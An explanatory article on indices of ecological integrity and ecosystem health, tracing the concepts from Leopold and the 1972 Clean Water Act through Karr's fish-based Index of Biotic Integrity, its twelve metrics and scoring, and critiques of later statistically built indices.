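# Indices of ecological integrity and ecosystem health, and their critiques

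## What do "ecological integrity" and "ecosystem health" mean?

An index of ecological integrity is a number that measures how closely the life in a river, lake or forest matches what the region would support with little or no human influence. The best known is the Index of Biotic Integrity (IBI), which the American biologist James Karr published in 1981 for stream fish. Other researchers have since adapted it to other animals and regions. Indices of ecosystem health rate how well an ecosystem functions and recovers from stress, whether or not it still resembles its unmodified state. Critics of both kinds of index object that an ecosystem is not an organism and cannot fall ill, that a single score hides what changed, and that every score depends on the state someone picked for comparison.

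The terms "integrity" and "health" are older than the indices. Both entered environmental ethics in the 1940s, and "integrity" entered American law in 1972, before anyone had defined it precisely enough to measure it.

### Leopold's integrity and land health

In the most quoted sentence of his essay *The Land Ethic*, the American forester Aldo Leopold (1949) called an action right if it helps to protect "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community" and wrong if it does the opposite. The community includes people, whom Leopold wanted to see as "plain member and citizen" of the land and no longer as its conqueror.

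Leopold's argument about wildflowers and songbirds gives the best clue to what he meant by integrity. Wisconsin has some 22,000 native species of higher plants and animals, and he doubted that more than 5 percent of them could be sold, eaten or otherwise put to economic use. He thought the rest were entitled to continue anyway because the community's stability depends on its integrity, a link he presented as his own belief. Integrity here means something like having all the parts in place, which is supposed to keep the community stable.

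Leopold defined land health as "the capacity of the land for self-renewal", a definition Karr (2004) quotes in *Beyond Definitions* when he credits Leopold with pioneering both concepts. In another essay, reprinted in 1990 as *Wilderness for Science*, Leopold called land an organism and listed the signs that it is sick: soil that loses fertility or washes away faster than it forms, abnormal floods and shortages, and species that vanish for no visible reason. Berkes, Doubleday and Cumming, in the journal *EcoHealth*, read land health as a combination of productive use, self-renewal and stewardship, so by their reading a farm could be healthy.

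### The 1972 law and the 1975 symposium

Before 1972, American water regulators started with how people wanted to use a river and then estimated how much waste it could take while still serving that use. The Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1972, commonly known as the Clean Water Act, instead aimed to "restore and maintain the chemical, physical, and biological integrity of the Nation's waters". An essay in *An Ecosystem Approach to the Integrity of the Great Lakes* (edited by Edwards and Regier, 1990) traces this use of "integrity" to the ecologist George Woodwell, who prompted it in 1971 and wanted a deep reform of how people live with the rest of nature. The House of Representatives' report on the bill came close to defining integrity when it described a natural ecosystem as one able to preserve itself at the levels believed to have existed before people disturbed it irreversibly.

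This left much unclear, so in March 1975 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held a symposium in Washington to clarify the word "integrity". The officials, industry representatives, academics and conservationists who attended disagreed. Henry Regier and Robert France, who later sorted the speakers' statements for Edwards and Regier, found positions ranging from zero discharge and the restructuring of society to slowing the rate of damage. One speaker thought people tacitly assumed that only pristine waters have integrity. Another replied that integrity "does not necessarily mean virginity" and doubted that an inanimate thing like water could have any. A third considered the goal a statement of philosophy that no index could yet define. Another speaker saw the law as Leopold's land ethic slowly coming true for water.

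EPA's history of the term, *Biological Integrity*, gives the two definitions that came out of the meeting. John Cairns defined integrity as the maintenance of a community structure and function that is either characteristic of the place or "deemed satisfactory to society". David Frey defined it as the capability of supporting a community comparable to that of the region's natural habitats. Under Cairns's definition, a muddy lake full of carp has integrity if the people around it are content with carp, whereas their contentment is irrelevant under Frey's.

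Karr (1991), in *Biological Integrity*, judged that no clear definition had emerged. As a result, regulators kept measuring mostly chemicals in effluent, which they knew how to measure. Karr cites a nationwide US Fish and Wildlife Service survey of degraded stream segments, which found that chemical problems reduced the potential for fish in 56 percent of them, damaged physical habitat in 49 percent, and altered flow in 67 percent. EPA's programmes at the time dealt with neither habitat nor flow. Karr (1996), in *Ecological Integrity and Ecological Health Are Not the Same*, complained that the country was carrying out the 1972 law as though its aim were "distilled water running down concrete conduits", although such a conduit could pass every chemical test and have no biological integrity.

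### The working definition, part by part

The definition of biological integrity that has lasted is Frey's, as extended by Karr and Dudley (1981) in *Ecological perspective on water quality goals*. Biological integrity, which Karr also calls "biotic integrity", is the capability of supporting and maintaining "a balanced, integrated, adaptive community of organisms" whose species composition, diversity and functional organization are "comparable to that of natural habitat of the region".

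"Capability of supporting and maintaining" means that integrity is a lasting capacity of the place. A river that has salmon only because a hatchery releases them every year does not maintain them.

*Balanced*, *integrated* and *adaptive* are the vaguest words in the definition. Frey explained them by describing how such a community behaves. It copes with the repeated stress of the seasons, tolerates normal swings in nutrients without disruption, resists change, and can recover even from quite major disturbances.

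Species composition is which species are present and in what proportions, and diversity is how many species there are. Functional organization, which Karr and Dudley added to Frey's wording, is how the community works, including which species eat which and how energy and nutrients move. If omnivores replace fish-eating predators in a stream, its functional organization changes even if the number of species stays the same.

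The clause "comparable to that of natural habitat of the region" means that integrity is judged against natural habitat in the same region. An undisturbed stream in Tennessee holds more fish species than one in Nebraska, so a species count that would be alarming in Tennessee may be good in Nebraska.

The comparison uses four common ecological terms. An assemblage is the set of organisms of one group, such as fish, that live together at a site. A native species is present in a region through evolution and natural dispersal, not because people brought it there. A baseline is the actual or hypothetical state with which someone compares a system. A reference condition is an ecological baseline that scientists estimate from little-disturbed sites, historical records or models. Regulators rely heavily on reference conditions. EPA's *About Biological Indicators* equates biological integrity with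 pristine or minimally disturbed conditions and describes the pass mark as some proportion of the reference condition. Choosing a baseline and turning the comparison into a score are both difficult.

Karr distinguishes *biological* integrity from *ecological* integrity, which he defines as the sum of physical, chemical and biological integrity, the three kinds named in the 1972 law. In 1988, Canada's Parliament amended its National Parks Act to give ecological integrity first priority. Many later authors use the term more loosely.

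### Elements and processes

By the 1990s Karr had reworded the definition in terms of elements and processes. Elements are countable items, such as genes, species and assemblages. Processes generate and maintain the elements; they include mutation, births and deaths, predation, energy flow, nutrient cycling and the movement of animals between local populations. In *Biological Integrity versus Biological Diversity as Policy Directives*, Angermeier and Karr (1994) wrote that a system has integrity when all the appropriate elements are present and all the processes occur at appropriate rates.

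The mention of rates allows a natural system to change without losing integrity. Local populations often die out, and migrants from nearby replace them. Angermeier and Karr count such a loss against integrity only if people have altered the rate of extinction or recolonization, for example by cutting a forest into fragments that animals cannot move between. On their account, only variation with human causes is variation in integrity, so two sites missing the same species might differ in integrity.

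Even if processes keep a system going, there are empirical reasons to track species too. In experiments in which researchers added nutrients or acid to whole lakes, species composition responded sooner and recovered more slowly than primary production, respiration or nutrient cycling did. A review of stressed aquatic systems, which Angermeier and Karr also cite, found many cases in which species composition changed but process rates did not, and no cases of the reverse. The likely reason is redundancy, meaning that several species can perform the same function, so it continues when one of them is lost. Species are therefore the better early warning. Someone who cares only about function may see nothing wrong with a lake that has lost several native species, which explains a good part of the disagreement between advocates of integrity and advocates of health.

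### Integrity is not diversity

Biological diversity is the variety of living things at every level, from genes through species to whole ecosystems, and biologists can express it as a count at any one level. Angermeier and Karr distinguish integrity from diversity because integrity, unlike diversity, covers processes as well as elements and refers to the evolutionary history of the place. If an exotic fish is introduced to a lake and no native species disappears, the lake's diversity rises because it has one more species, but its integrity falls.

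Their best documented case comes from the Apalachicola River in the southeastern United States. Human activity in the basin reduced the flow of fresh water into the estuary, which became saltier. The number of fish species rose, but the estuary became less productive and lost its function as a nursery for young fish. A manager who wanted maximum diversity would have some reason to welcome the change, but one who wanted integrity would restore the old salinity pattern and accept fewer species.

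Some biologists count processes as part of diversity, and some count introduced species as a legitimate addition to it. Angermeier and Karr reject both views, and would leave introduced species out of any assessment of biodiversity. Excluding them fits a little awkwardly with their own example, because the exotic fish then doesn't raise diversity at all. The Apalachicola case works better, because the count there rose with a change in the water, without any stocking.

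### Integrity is not health

In 1986 Karr and several colleagues called a biological system healthy when it realizes its inherent potential, its condition is stable, it can repair itself after a disturbance, and it needs little outside support. This definition of health is hard to tell apart from integrity. Karr distinguished the two in a 1996 essay, which argued that integrity implies correspondence with an original condition and is the right goal for places that people have modified little. Health, in the same essay, implies a flourishing condition and is the goal for places that people farm, log, stock with fish or build on, where it is unreasonable to expect the original community to return.

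He gave two tests for healthy use of land:

- it does not degrade the site for future use, as happens when soil erodes or groundwater runs down;
- it does not degrade areas beyond the site, as happens when pollutants or eroded soil end up somewhere else.

Neither test requires native species, so a wheat field with almost no wild plants could in principle pass both. Even so, Karr thought that most modern farming and urban land use fails them.

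Karr's 2004 article places both ideas on a gradient of biological condition, with integrity at the top and a place where almost nothing lives at the bottom. Karr puts the most remote sites in Mount Rainier National Park near the top and a channelized stream in downtown Seattle near the bottom. Health is a threshold somewhere along this gradient. Sites with integrity are above it, and so are some sites without. Where the threshold falls depends partly on what people want, since a duck hunter, a carp fisherman and a swimmer will not call the same water healthy. But their agreement alone isn't enough, because Karr considers a place unhealthy if the use they prefer cannot last. How far this makes health a matter of values is disputed.

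Ecosystem health and ecological integrity may also differ in whether people can restore them. *Leopold's Land Ethic*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, treats integrity as a kind of wildness and concludes that people can improve an ecosystem's health, for instance by ridding a forest of an insect pest, but not its integrity. Karr thinks that managers of degraded wildlife refuges may be able to restore integrity. The 1972 law's aim to "restore and maintain" integrity also implies that restoration is possible. The answer depends on whether integrity means the present state of the community and its processes, which people can sometimes bring back, or a history free of interference, which they cannot.

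### The word in current global targets

Integrity is now also an international goal. According to *Reconciling Different Forms of Ecological Integrity* (Mendez Angarita, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the Convention on Biological Diversity defines ecological integrity as an ecosystem's capacity to keep its structure, composition and functioning "within a natural range of variability" over time. Like Frey's definition, this one describes a capacity and appeals to nature, but it compares the ecosystem with a range of states and does not explicitly refer to the region's natural habitat.

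In 2022, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. Its Target 1 concerns conserving ecosystems of high ecological integrity, and to apply it, governments have to know where those ecosystems are. Mendez Angarita and colleagues compared global maps of integrity on land and found that 73 percent of the land surface has conservation value according to at least one map, while less than 1 percent has high integrity according to all of them.

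Some of that gap is an artefact, because the maps had different purposes and several score land on a continuous scale. Where a map's makers had given no cut-off for "high" integrity, the researchers set an arbitrary one, though they tested how much it mattered. The larger problem is that the maps measure different things. Most record structure, which in practice means the absence of roads, settlements, cropland and lights at night. A smaller number estimate composition, for instance by modelling how many species and individuals remain compared with undisturbed habitat, but even these rely on data about human pressure. A tract of forest can therefore qualify as high in integrity because satellite data show no people there, although hunters may have emptied it of large animals. Karr's indices, by contrast, are based on direct counts of animals netted from the water.

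## How does Karr's index score a stream?

Karr's 1981 fish index turns a single catch into a number from 12 to 60. A biologist nets a short stretch of stream, identifies and counts the fish, grades twelve features of the catch against what a stream of that size in that region would hold with little human influence, and adds up the grades. Karr had spent seven years developing the procedure in watersheds in two midwestern states, but in *Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities* he called it preliminary and asked other biologists to try it and improve it.

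### Why not measure chemicals, or diversity?

Karr objected both to the chemical standards that regulators used and to the way they sampled. Agencies set limits for one contaminant at a time, often from tests of the dose that kills animals quickly. Such limits don't account for natural differences between places in substances such as iron and zinc, for contaminants that do more harm together than apart, or for doses that leave a fish alive but stunted or unable to breed. A brief event, such as a flush of pesticide after a storm, can pass between sampling visits, and nobody can measure every substance that might matter. Chemical sampling also misses damage to habitat and flow.

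Fish are in the water the whole time, so a survey of them can reveal damage from any of these causes, though it can't by itself identify the cause. Karr accepted this limitation because he intended the survey as a quick and fairly cheap first check. An agency could then pay for fuller monitoring wherever the fish were in poor shape.

*Assessing Biological Integrity in Running Waters* (Karr, Fausch and colleagues, 1986), the fullest account of the method, describes its use on Copper Slough, a stream in east-central Illinois that received treated sewage. While the treatment plant chlorinated its effluent, the index was much lower downstream of the outfall than upstream. Once the plant stopped chlorinating, the two sites no longer differed statistically, and an expensive further stage of treatment aimed at nitrogen brought no gain. A chemical test would have detected the chlorine, but the fish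 counts showed that removing it was worthwhile and that the nitrogen stage, at least for the fish, was not.

Ecologists already had a standard way to sum up a biological sample, the diversity index. The best known is Shannon's:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of individuals that belong to species i. H rises with both the number of species and evenness, which is how equally the individuals are spread among the species. Karr avoided H because it mixes the two. Suppose a stream has ten species, with one making up 91 percent of the fish and the other nine 1 percent each. H is then about 0.5. If pollution wipes out seven of the rare species and leaves the remaining three species equally common, H more than doubles, to 1.1. Karr and colleagues warn that a manager could mistake such a rise for an improvement.

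H also doesn't depend on which species are present. If each bass in a river were replaced by a carp, and the river had no carp before, H would stay the same, but Karr wanted an index that would fall.

### Why fish?

Biologists monitoring streams had mostly used diatoms, which are microscopic algae, and the invertebrates that live on the stream bed. Karr agreed that the best programme would survey several groups, but he doubted that agencies had the time or money. If they could survey only one group, he thought it should be fish.

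Some of Karr's reasons for using fish are biological. A fish assemblage usually includes plant-eaters, insect-eaters and fish-eaters, and some of these eat food that falls in from the land. Its condition therefore reflects much of what happens in and around the stream. Fish live even in very small streams and in all but the most polluted water. Many also live for years and travel some distance, so according to the 1986 account, they reflect conditions over a longer time and a larger area than diatoms do.

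Other reasons for using fish are practical. A technician can learn to identify fish fairly quickly, and can usually sort the catch on the bank and put it back. Diatom and insect samples go to a laboratory, and Karr and colleagues remark that many sit there unprocessed. The public also cares about fish, and the law refers to "fishable" waters.

Karr's case for using fish rests largely on practical reasons, which don't show that fish are more sensitive to damage than insects are. He conceded that nets catch some species more easily than others, that fish move about daily and seasonally, and that field crews are expensive, but he thought other groups of organisms had drawbacks just as large. American states have since adopted versions of the index for invertebrates and algae as well as fish, according to the EPA's overview, *An Introduction to the Index of Biotic Integrity*.

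### The twelve metrics

Karr sorted his metrics into two groups. Seven of them concern species composition and richness:

- **Number of species.** Other things being equal, a stream loses species as it degrades.
- **Intolerant species.** These are the first to decline when people alter a stream. The southern redbelly dace and the longear sunfish are midwestern examples. Their absence is meant to show early damage.
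- **Darters.** These small relatives of the perch feed and breed on the stream bed, so they suffer when silt covers it, when someone dredges or straightens the channel, or when oxygen runs low.
- **Suckers.** Many species tolerate neither habitat damage nor chemical pollution, and they live long enough to reflect several years of conditions.
- **Sunfish other than the green sunfish.** They live in pools, and decline when the pools deteriorate or lose the cover in which fish shelter.
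- **Proportion of green sunfish.** This hardy species is incidental in good midwestern streams and may dominate bad ones.
- **Proportion of hybrids.** Related species often keep apart by breeding over different kinds of stream bed. When people make the bed more uniform, the species interbreed more.

Karr called the other five "ecological factors":

- **Number of individuals.** For the same netting effort, a poor site generally yields fewer fish.
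- **Proportion of omnivores.** Fish that eat both plants and animals can switch when one food becomes unreliable, so they gain on the specialists as a stream declines.
- **Proportion of insectivorous cyprinids.** These are the insect-eating members of the minnow family, and they lose ground when the supply of insects becomes unreliable.
- **Proportion of top carnivores.** A healthy population of fish-eaters such as smallmouth bass or walleye suggests that the food web beneath them is working.
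- **Proportion with disease, tumours, fin damage and other anomalies.** A high figure points to severe degradation.

The three feeding metrics are proxies for the processes in Karr's definition of integrity. Measuring how much energy a stream produces and which organisms consume it is slow and expensive, so he inferred both from the diets of the fish present.

Some of the metrics overlap. Karr noted that insectivorous minnows tend to decline as omnivores increase, so a stream where omnivores replace these minnows loses points twice. The 1986 defence is that the metrics respond over different parts of the range of degradation. Darters may disappear from a stream that is only moderately degraded, after which the darter metric can't register further decline. The share of diseased fish, by contrast, stays near zero until conditions are severe.

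### From a catch to a class

The first step is to catch a representative sample of the whole fish assemblage. Biologists cannot use the index if they net only large fish or only the species that anglers want. Karr excluded only fish in their first year that were small enough to slip through a 6-millimetre mesh. In a small stream, he found that sampling 100 metres was enough if the stretch included the main habitats, such as pools and riffles (shallow, fast-flowing sections). In large rivers, he recommended sampling in one-kilometre units from a boat, using electric gear to stun the fish. He preferred early summer, when catches vary least from year to year.

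The biologist then grades each metric minus, zero or plus. A plus means that the value is about what the stream's size and region lead one to expect without human influence, and a minus means that it is far off. Zero is the middle grade and does not mean zero points. A minus is worth 1 point, a zero 3 and a plus 5, so twelve minuses make 12 and twelve pluses make 60. Karr gave tentative ranges for the total:

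| Class | Total | What the biologist typically finds |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 57–60 | All the species expected, including the most intolerant, with a full range of ages |
| Good | 48–52 | Somewhat fewer species, with the most intolerant going first |
| Fair | 39–44 | Fewer intolerant species, more omnivores, few old top predators |
| Poor | 28–35 | Mostly omnivores and tolerant species; hybrids and diseased fish often present |
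| Very poor | 23 or less | Few fish, mostly introduced or very tolerant; disease and hybrids common |
| No fish | 0 | Nothing, after repeated sampling |

The gaps between classes are deliberate. A total of 46 falls between good and fair, so the biologist has to go back to the metrics and decide. Karr classed one site on the Little Calumet River near Chicago as very poor, although its total of 24 was just above the limit for that class. A site without fish is labeled 0, which is outside the scale because the lowest possible total is 12.

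The sum of twelve odd numbers is always even, so the odd totals in these ranges cannot occur. The 1986 account gives revised ranges of 58–60, 48–52, 40–44, 28–34 and 12–22. These are no stricter than the earlier ranges, because they only drop impossible totals from the ends.

### Three streams, metric by metric

Karr's main example comes from Black Creek, a farming watershed in Allen County, Indiana, where he was studying how agriculture affects water quality. Station 6 lay among intensively managed fields. The Wertz Woods site, on a stream of similar size, had a natural channel through a small wood and somewhat better water quality. Both samples date from 19 June 1975. For contrast, he also scored Jordan Creek, another headwater stream, in east-central Illinois. In the table below, the count or percentage Karr reported comes before each arrow, and the points come after it.

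| Metric | Station 6 | Wertz Woods | Jordan Creek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 6 → 3 | 9 → 5 | 18 → 5 |
| Intolerant species | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 4 → 5 |
| Darter species | 0 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 3 → 5 |
| Sucker species | 0 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 3 → 5 |
| Sunfish species | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 3 → 5 |
| Green sunfish | 0% → 5 | 0% → 5 | 0% → 5 |
| Hybrids | 0% → 5 | 0% → 5 | 0% → 5 |
| Individuals | 63 → 3 | 122 → 5 | 153 → 5 |
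| Omnivores | 57% → 1 | 16% → 5 | 5% → 5 |
| Insectivorous cyprinids | 43% → 5 | 66% → 5 | 42% → 5 |
| Top carnivores | 0% → 1 | 0% → 1 | 3% → 3 |
| Diseased or damaged fish | 0% → 5 | 0% → 5 | 0% → 5 |
| **Total** | **32 (poor)** | **44 (fair)** | **58 (excellent)** |

Station 6 has six minuses, two zeros and four pluses, which make 6 + 6 + 20 = 32. Most of that comes from the pluses, three of which are for the absence of green sunfish, hybrids and diseased fish. Only the fourth is for fish that were present, the insect-eating minnows. The stream had no sunfish at all, so it scored 1 out of 5 on the sunfish metric but the full 5 on the green sunfish metric. A total of 32 out of 60 also looks better than it is, because the scale starts at 12. Station 6 is 20 points up a 48-point range, or about two-fifths of the way.

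Awarding points for the absence of a problem is defensible if the metrics cover different parts of the range of stream conditions, since a stream without diseased fish is better off than one full of them. But it means that much of a poor site's score shows only that its condition could be worse.

Wertz Woods leads by 12 points. Omnivores account for 4 of them, and the number of species, the number of fish, the darters and the suckers for 2 each. The 2 points for suckers come from a single white sucker, the hardiest species in Karr's ranking of that family. The darter was a johnny darter, again the hardiest of its family. Karr even mentions that johnny darters without any other darters are a sign of degradation, but he left this out of the criteria, so at Wertz Woods the johnny darter raised the total. (His figure of 66 percent for insectivorous minnows also looks low. His own species list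 gives about 80 percent, though the grade is a plus either way.)

The two Black Creek samples are also a fair test of Shannon's index. Calculated from Karr's species lists, H is 1.35 at Station 6 and 1.60 at Wertz Woods, so it ranks them in the same order as his index. H combines the number of species with how evenly the fish are spread among them. Wertz Woods has more species, but the fish at Station 6 are slightly more evenly spread. The clearest difference between the streams is that omnivores made up more than half the catch at one and a sixth at the other, which H does not measure.

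Jordan Creek received eleven pluses. Its only zero was for top carnivores, at 3 percent of the fish.

Wertz Woods had scored 44, but in 1976 a badly executed attempt to stabilize the banks upstream washed sediment into the wood, although nobody had touched the channel there. Karr and colleagues report that the scores dropped sharply and then recovered slowly. Across the watershed, most sites stayed near their long-term average despite large sums spent on limiting the effects of farming. *Spatial and Temporal Variability of the Index of Biotic Integrity* (1987), by Karr and three of his co-authors, likewise found little or no improvement after the soil and water conservation work.

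### How much is judgement?

Karr warned his readers about nearly every number in the scheme, and wrote that he had assigned the values 1, 3 and 5 arbitrarily. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 would rank every set of sites in the same order. But the ranking does depend on the steps being equal and on all twelve metrics having the same weight, so that losing every darter lowers a stream's score exactly as much as an outbreak of disease. Karr gave no argument for either choice.

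Karr hesitated to publish class limits out of "concern that they will be accepted uncritically". He wanted people to use the total only as a summary, alongside the metrics. He also required a trained biologist who knows the local fish, because the paper gives no general figure for how many species a stream should have.

Karr's own grades show how much the score depended on the person assigning it. He gave Wertz Woods a plus for nine species. Station 219, a headwater site on the Fox River in Illinois, got only a zero for sixteen, although he suggests elsewhere in the paper that 10 to 15 is normal for an Illinois headwater. He may have had good reasons, since streams in different watersheds can support quite different numbers of fish, but a reader cannot work out those reasons from the paper.

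Karr and colleagues reply that every method of assessing water involves judgement, including the choice of a safe limit for a chemical. This is true, but the judgement comes at different points. Once an agency has set a limit for zinc, two competent chemists with the same bottle of water should reach the same verdict, whereas two biologists with the same bucket of fish could honestly disagree about the 1981 grades. Karr and colleagues still thought it dangerous to leave the calculation to software, because they saw the interpretation as the valuable part.

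They also warned against treating the score as the goal, because the metrics depend on the stream's integrity and not the other way around. Stocking a stream with bass, for example, raises its share of top carnivores and perhaps its total score, but the gain is pointless if the bass have little chance of surviving there.

### Putting numbers on the expectation

In *Regional Application of an Index of Biotic Integrity*, Fausch, Karr and Yant (1984) used a graph to replace part of the biologist's judgement. Five of the twelve metrics count species (all species, darters, suckers, sunfish and intolerant species), and larger streams naturally have more species. Using historical fish records from seven midwestern watersheds, they plotted the number of species at each site against stream size.

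The researchers could measure a stream's size by its order. The smallest streams in a watershed are first order, two first-order streams join to form a second-order stream, two second-order streams form a third-order stream, and so on. When the number of species at each site is plotted against stream order, the points fill a right triangle, because small streams never have many species, while larger ones may have many or few. The sloping upper edge is the line of maximum species richness, which the researchers fitted by eye to include about 95 percent of the sites.

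They used the upper edge rather than an average because pollution, bad luck and poor netting can all make a catch smaller than the stream's potential, but very little can make it larger. An average would build existing damage into the expectation. Pooling catches from several dates would inflate the count, but Karr and colleagues forbid it.

The area under the line is then divided into three equal bands. If the line stands at M species for streams of a given size, a site with n species scores as follows:

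- 5 if n is more than two-thirds of M;
- 3 if n is between one-third and two-thirds of M;
- 1 if n is less than one-third of M.

If M is 20, a stream needs at least 14 species for a score of 5 and at least 7 for a score of 3. Separate lines for darters, suckers, sunfish and intolerant species work the same way, but they are rarely smooth because each group has so few species.

The lines differ between regions. At any stream order, woodland streams in states such as Illinois, Michigan and Kentucky hold more species than streams on the Great Plains, so the same catch can score a 5 in Nebraska and a 3 in Kentucky. Fausch and colleagues found that, within a uniform watershed, the resulting index no longer depended on stream order, as it should not if the correction for size works. They also found that the index agreed with the judgments of biologists who knew the watersheds. This is weaker support,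 because Karr designed the index to formalize such judgments. The accuracy of each line depends on the streams used to draw it, which is a difficulty for any reference condition.

For the other metrics, the 1986 account sets bands directly. These are the criteria for third-order streams in the basin of the Embarras River in Illinois, where the species line came from 72 of the least disturbed sites:

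| Metric | 5 points | 3 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 10 or more | 4–9 | 0–3 |
| Darter species | 3 or more | 1–2 | 0 |
| Sunfish species | 2 or more | 1 | 0 |
| Sucker species | 2 or more | 1 | 0 |
| Intolerant species | 3 or more | 1–2 | 0 |
| Green sunfish | under 5% | 5–20% | over 20% |
| Omnivores | under 20% | 20–45% | over 45% |
| Insectivorous cyprinids | over 45% | 20–45% | under 20% |
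| Top carnivores | over 5% | 1–5% | under 1% |
| Individuals | over 200 | 51–200 | 50 or fewer |
| Hybrids | none | up to 1% | over 1% |
| Diseased or damaged fish | up to 2% | over 2%, up to 5% | over 5% |

(The original prints the bands for the number of individuals in reverse, but scores its own examples as shown here.)

Fixed bands make the scoring repeatable, but they also let a small difference in a sample change a score sharply. In any sample of fewer than 100 fish, a single hybrid is more than 1 percent and drops the hybrid metric straight from 5 to 1. Jordan Creek's 42 percent of insectivorous minnows earned a plus in 1981 but falls in the middle fixed band. With its other grades unchanged, the creek's total would drop from 58 to 56, which is below the excellent class and in the gap beneath it.

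Site X, one of the Embarras examples, shows that a total score can rest on very little evidence. The sample contained 14 fish, and the site scored 32, the same as Station 6. Two smallmouth bass made up 14 percent of the catch and earned 5 points for top carnivores. Two species of sunfish earned another 5, although one was the green sunfish, which the 1986 version counts here and the 1981 version did not. Hybrids and disease added 10 points even though there were no data on either, because the authors recommend a 5 for each when its data are missing. They call this conservative, in the sense that it can score a degraded site too high but avoids a false alarm. If both metrics had deserved a 1, Site X would have scored 24.

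Other users adapted the index. Simon and Lyons, in *Application of the Index of Biotic Integrity to Evaluate Water Resource Integrity*, treat it as a family of indices that share a method but often use different metrics. The Natural Resources Conservation Service's *Fish Assemblages as Indicators of the Biological Condition of Streams and Watersheds* (2003), written for conservation work in small American watersheds, still scores each metric by how far its value departs from that in the region's least impaired streams.

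Karr and colleagues advise concluding that a site has changed only if two of its totals differ by at least 4 points, or by more if the stream is degraded or the sampling was poor. They also rule out comparing totals between regions, but allow comparing class names. This is a little odd, because the class comes from the total. It makes sense only if the biologist has also checked the fish against the written description of the class.

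## How well do such indices detect damage, and what can a single score hide?

Karr left much of the work to an experienced biologist, whereas people who build an index today mostly use statistics. They calculate dozens or hundreds of metrics, keep the ones that differ between damaged and undamaged sites, and check whether the total score follows human disturbance. It usually does, but this is weaker evidence if they checked the index on the same sites they used to build it. Even when the total follows disturbance closely, two streams with quite different problems can get the same score.

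### From 34 metrics to eight

An index for South Korean streams shows the standard procedure. In *A Multimetric Benthic Macroinvertebrate Index for the Assessment of Stream Biotic Integrity*, Jun, Won and colleagues (2012) used benthic macroinvertebrates, the insects, worms, snails and other small stream-bed animals visible without a microscope. Most of their data came from a May 2009 survey, part of a national programme with 720 sampling sites.

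The researchers sorted the sites by land use, water quality and habitat, without looking at the animals. A reference site needed more than 60 percent forest in its watershed, limited farmland and development, clean water, and a bed made mostly of coarse material. The programme concentrated on rivers that needed restoring, so only 39 of its sites passed, and the researchers added 96 samples from streams in two national parks. They classed 236 sites as impaired.

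They then calculated 34 candidate metrics and discarded 26. Thirteen had values too low or too variable at the reference sites to reveal a decline, and thirteen more largely duplicated another metric. Duplication is usually measured by the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation. They generally dropped one metric from any pair with an r above 0.80. For each of the remaining eight, the middle half of the values at reference sites did not overlap the middle half at impaired sites. These eight include the number of taxa (species, or broader groups where the species are hard to tell apart), the share of mayflies, stoneflies and caddisflies, and Shannon's index, which Karr had refused to use.

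Like Karr, the researchers gave 5, 3 or 1 points per metric, but they set the cutoffs from the reference sites. Those sites had between 13 and 53 taxa, and about three-quarters of them had at least 24. A stream therefore scores 5 for 24 or more taxa, 3 for 13 to 23, and 1 for 12 or fewer. Seven metrics are scored this way. The eighth, an older Korean pollution index, discriminated less well, so its maximum score is 3. Totals run from 8 to 38 and fall into four classes: poor (8–15), fair (16–23), good (24–31) and excellent (32–38).

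The index rated 83 percent of the reference sites excellent and the rest good, and 91.5 percent of the impaired sites fair or poor. Jun and colleagues had used these same sites to choose the metrics and set the limits.

### A test on wetlands set aside in advance

Cooper, Lamberti and colleagues (2018), in *An expanded fish-based index of biotic integrity for Great Lakes coastal wetlands*, used samples collected from 2011 to 2015 at 470 wetlands around all five lakes. This gave them enough data to hold half of it back. Field crews left three fyke nets, boxlike traps with long guiding wings, overnight in each patch of vegetation they sampled. They caught more than 359,000 fish of 113 species. Because different fish live among different plants, the researchers built separate indices for bulrush, cattail, water lily and submerged vegetation.

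The researchers doubted that they could find true reference sites, so they measured how disturbed each wetland was relative to the others. They ranked the wetlands by water quality and by how much farmland, development, forest and wetland lay within 1 kilometre and within 20 kilometres, then added the ranks to get a score called SumRank. A high SumRank means clean water and little development.

For each vegetation type, they randomly assigned half the wetlands to building the index and half to testing it. Their candidate metrics covered diversity, introduced species, feeding, habitat, body size, lifespan and tolerance of disturbance, along with the catch of each of the 25 most common species. They favoured metrics that correlated with several measures of disturbance and removed near-duplicates. They scored each metric 0, 1 or 2, mostly setting the cutoffs at visible breaks in a plot of the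 data. Finally, they left out each metric in turn and dropped it if the index followed SumRank just as well without it. This left 10 metrics each for cattail and water lily and 11 each for bulrush and submerged vegetation. They rescaled every total to a range of 0 to 100.

The bulrush, cattail and lily indices correlated with SumRank at 0.657 or better in the half of the data used to build them, and at 0.615 or better in the half set aside. The index for submerged vegetation correlated more weakly, at 0.483 and 0.468 respectively, and showed no significant relation in two of the five years. Cooper and colleagues suggest that this is because "submerged vegetation" covers plants of too many shapes, which offer fish different kinds of habitat.

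A correlation of 0.615 is respectable for fieldwork, but it means that a straight-line relation with SumRank accounts for only 38 percent of the variation in scores (0.615 squared). For submerged vegetation the share is 22 percent. Such an index can rank large groups of wetlands: 56 percent of Lake Erie's wetlands fell in its lowest class, compared with 6 percent of Lake Superior's. It is much less reliable for deciding which of two neighbouring wetlands is in worse condition.

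The class names also imply more than the test supports. The researchers set the limits so that each of the five classes would hold about a fifth of the wetlands. The top class, "reference quality", is therefore roughly the best fifth of the wetlands sampled. If every wetland around the lakes deteriorated and the classes were redrawn the same way, about a fifth would still be classed as reference quality.

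### How much of the correlation is built in?

If a researcher keeps only the metrics that respond to disturbance, the index made from them will correlate with disturbance at the sites used for the selection, but some of that correlation may be due to chance. At a significance threshold of 1 percent, about one in every hundred irrelevant metrics will pass the test, so a researcher who tries enough of them can build an index that correlates strongly with disturbance at those sites from irrelevant metrics alone.

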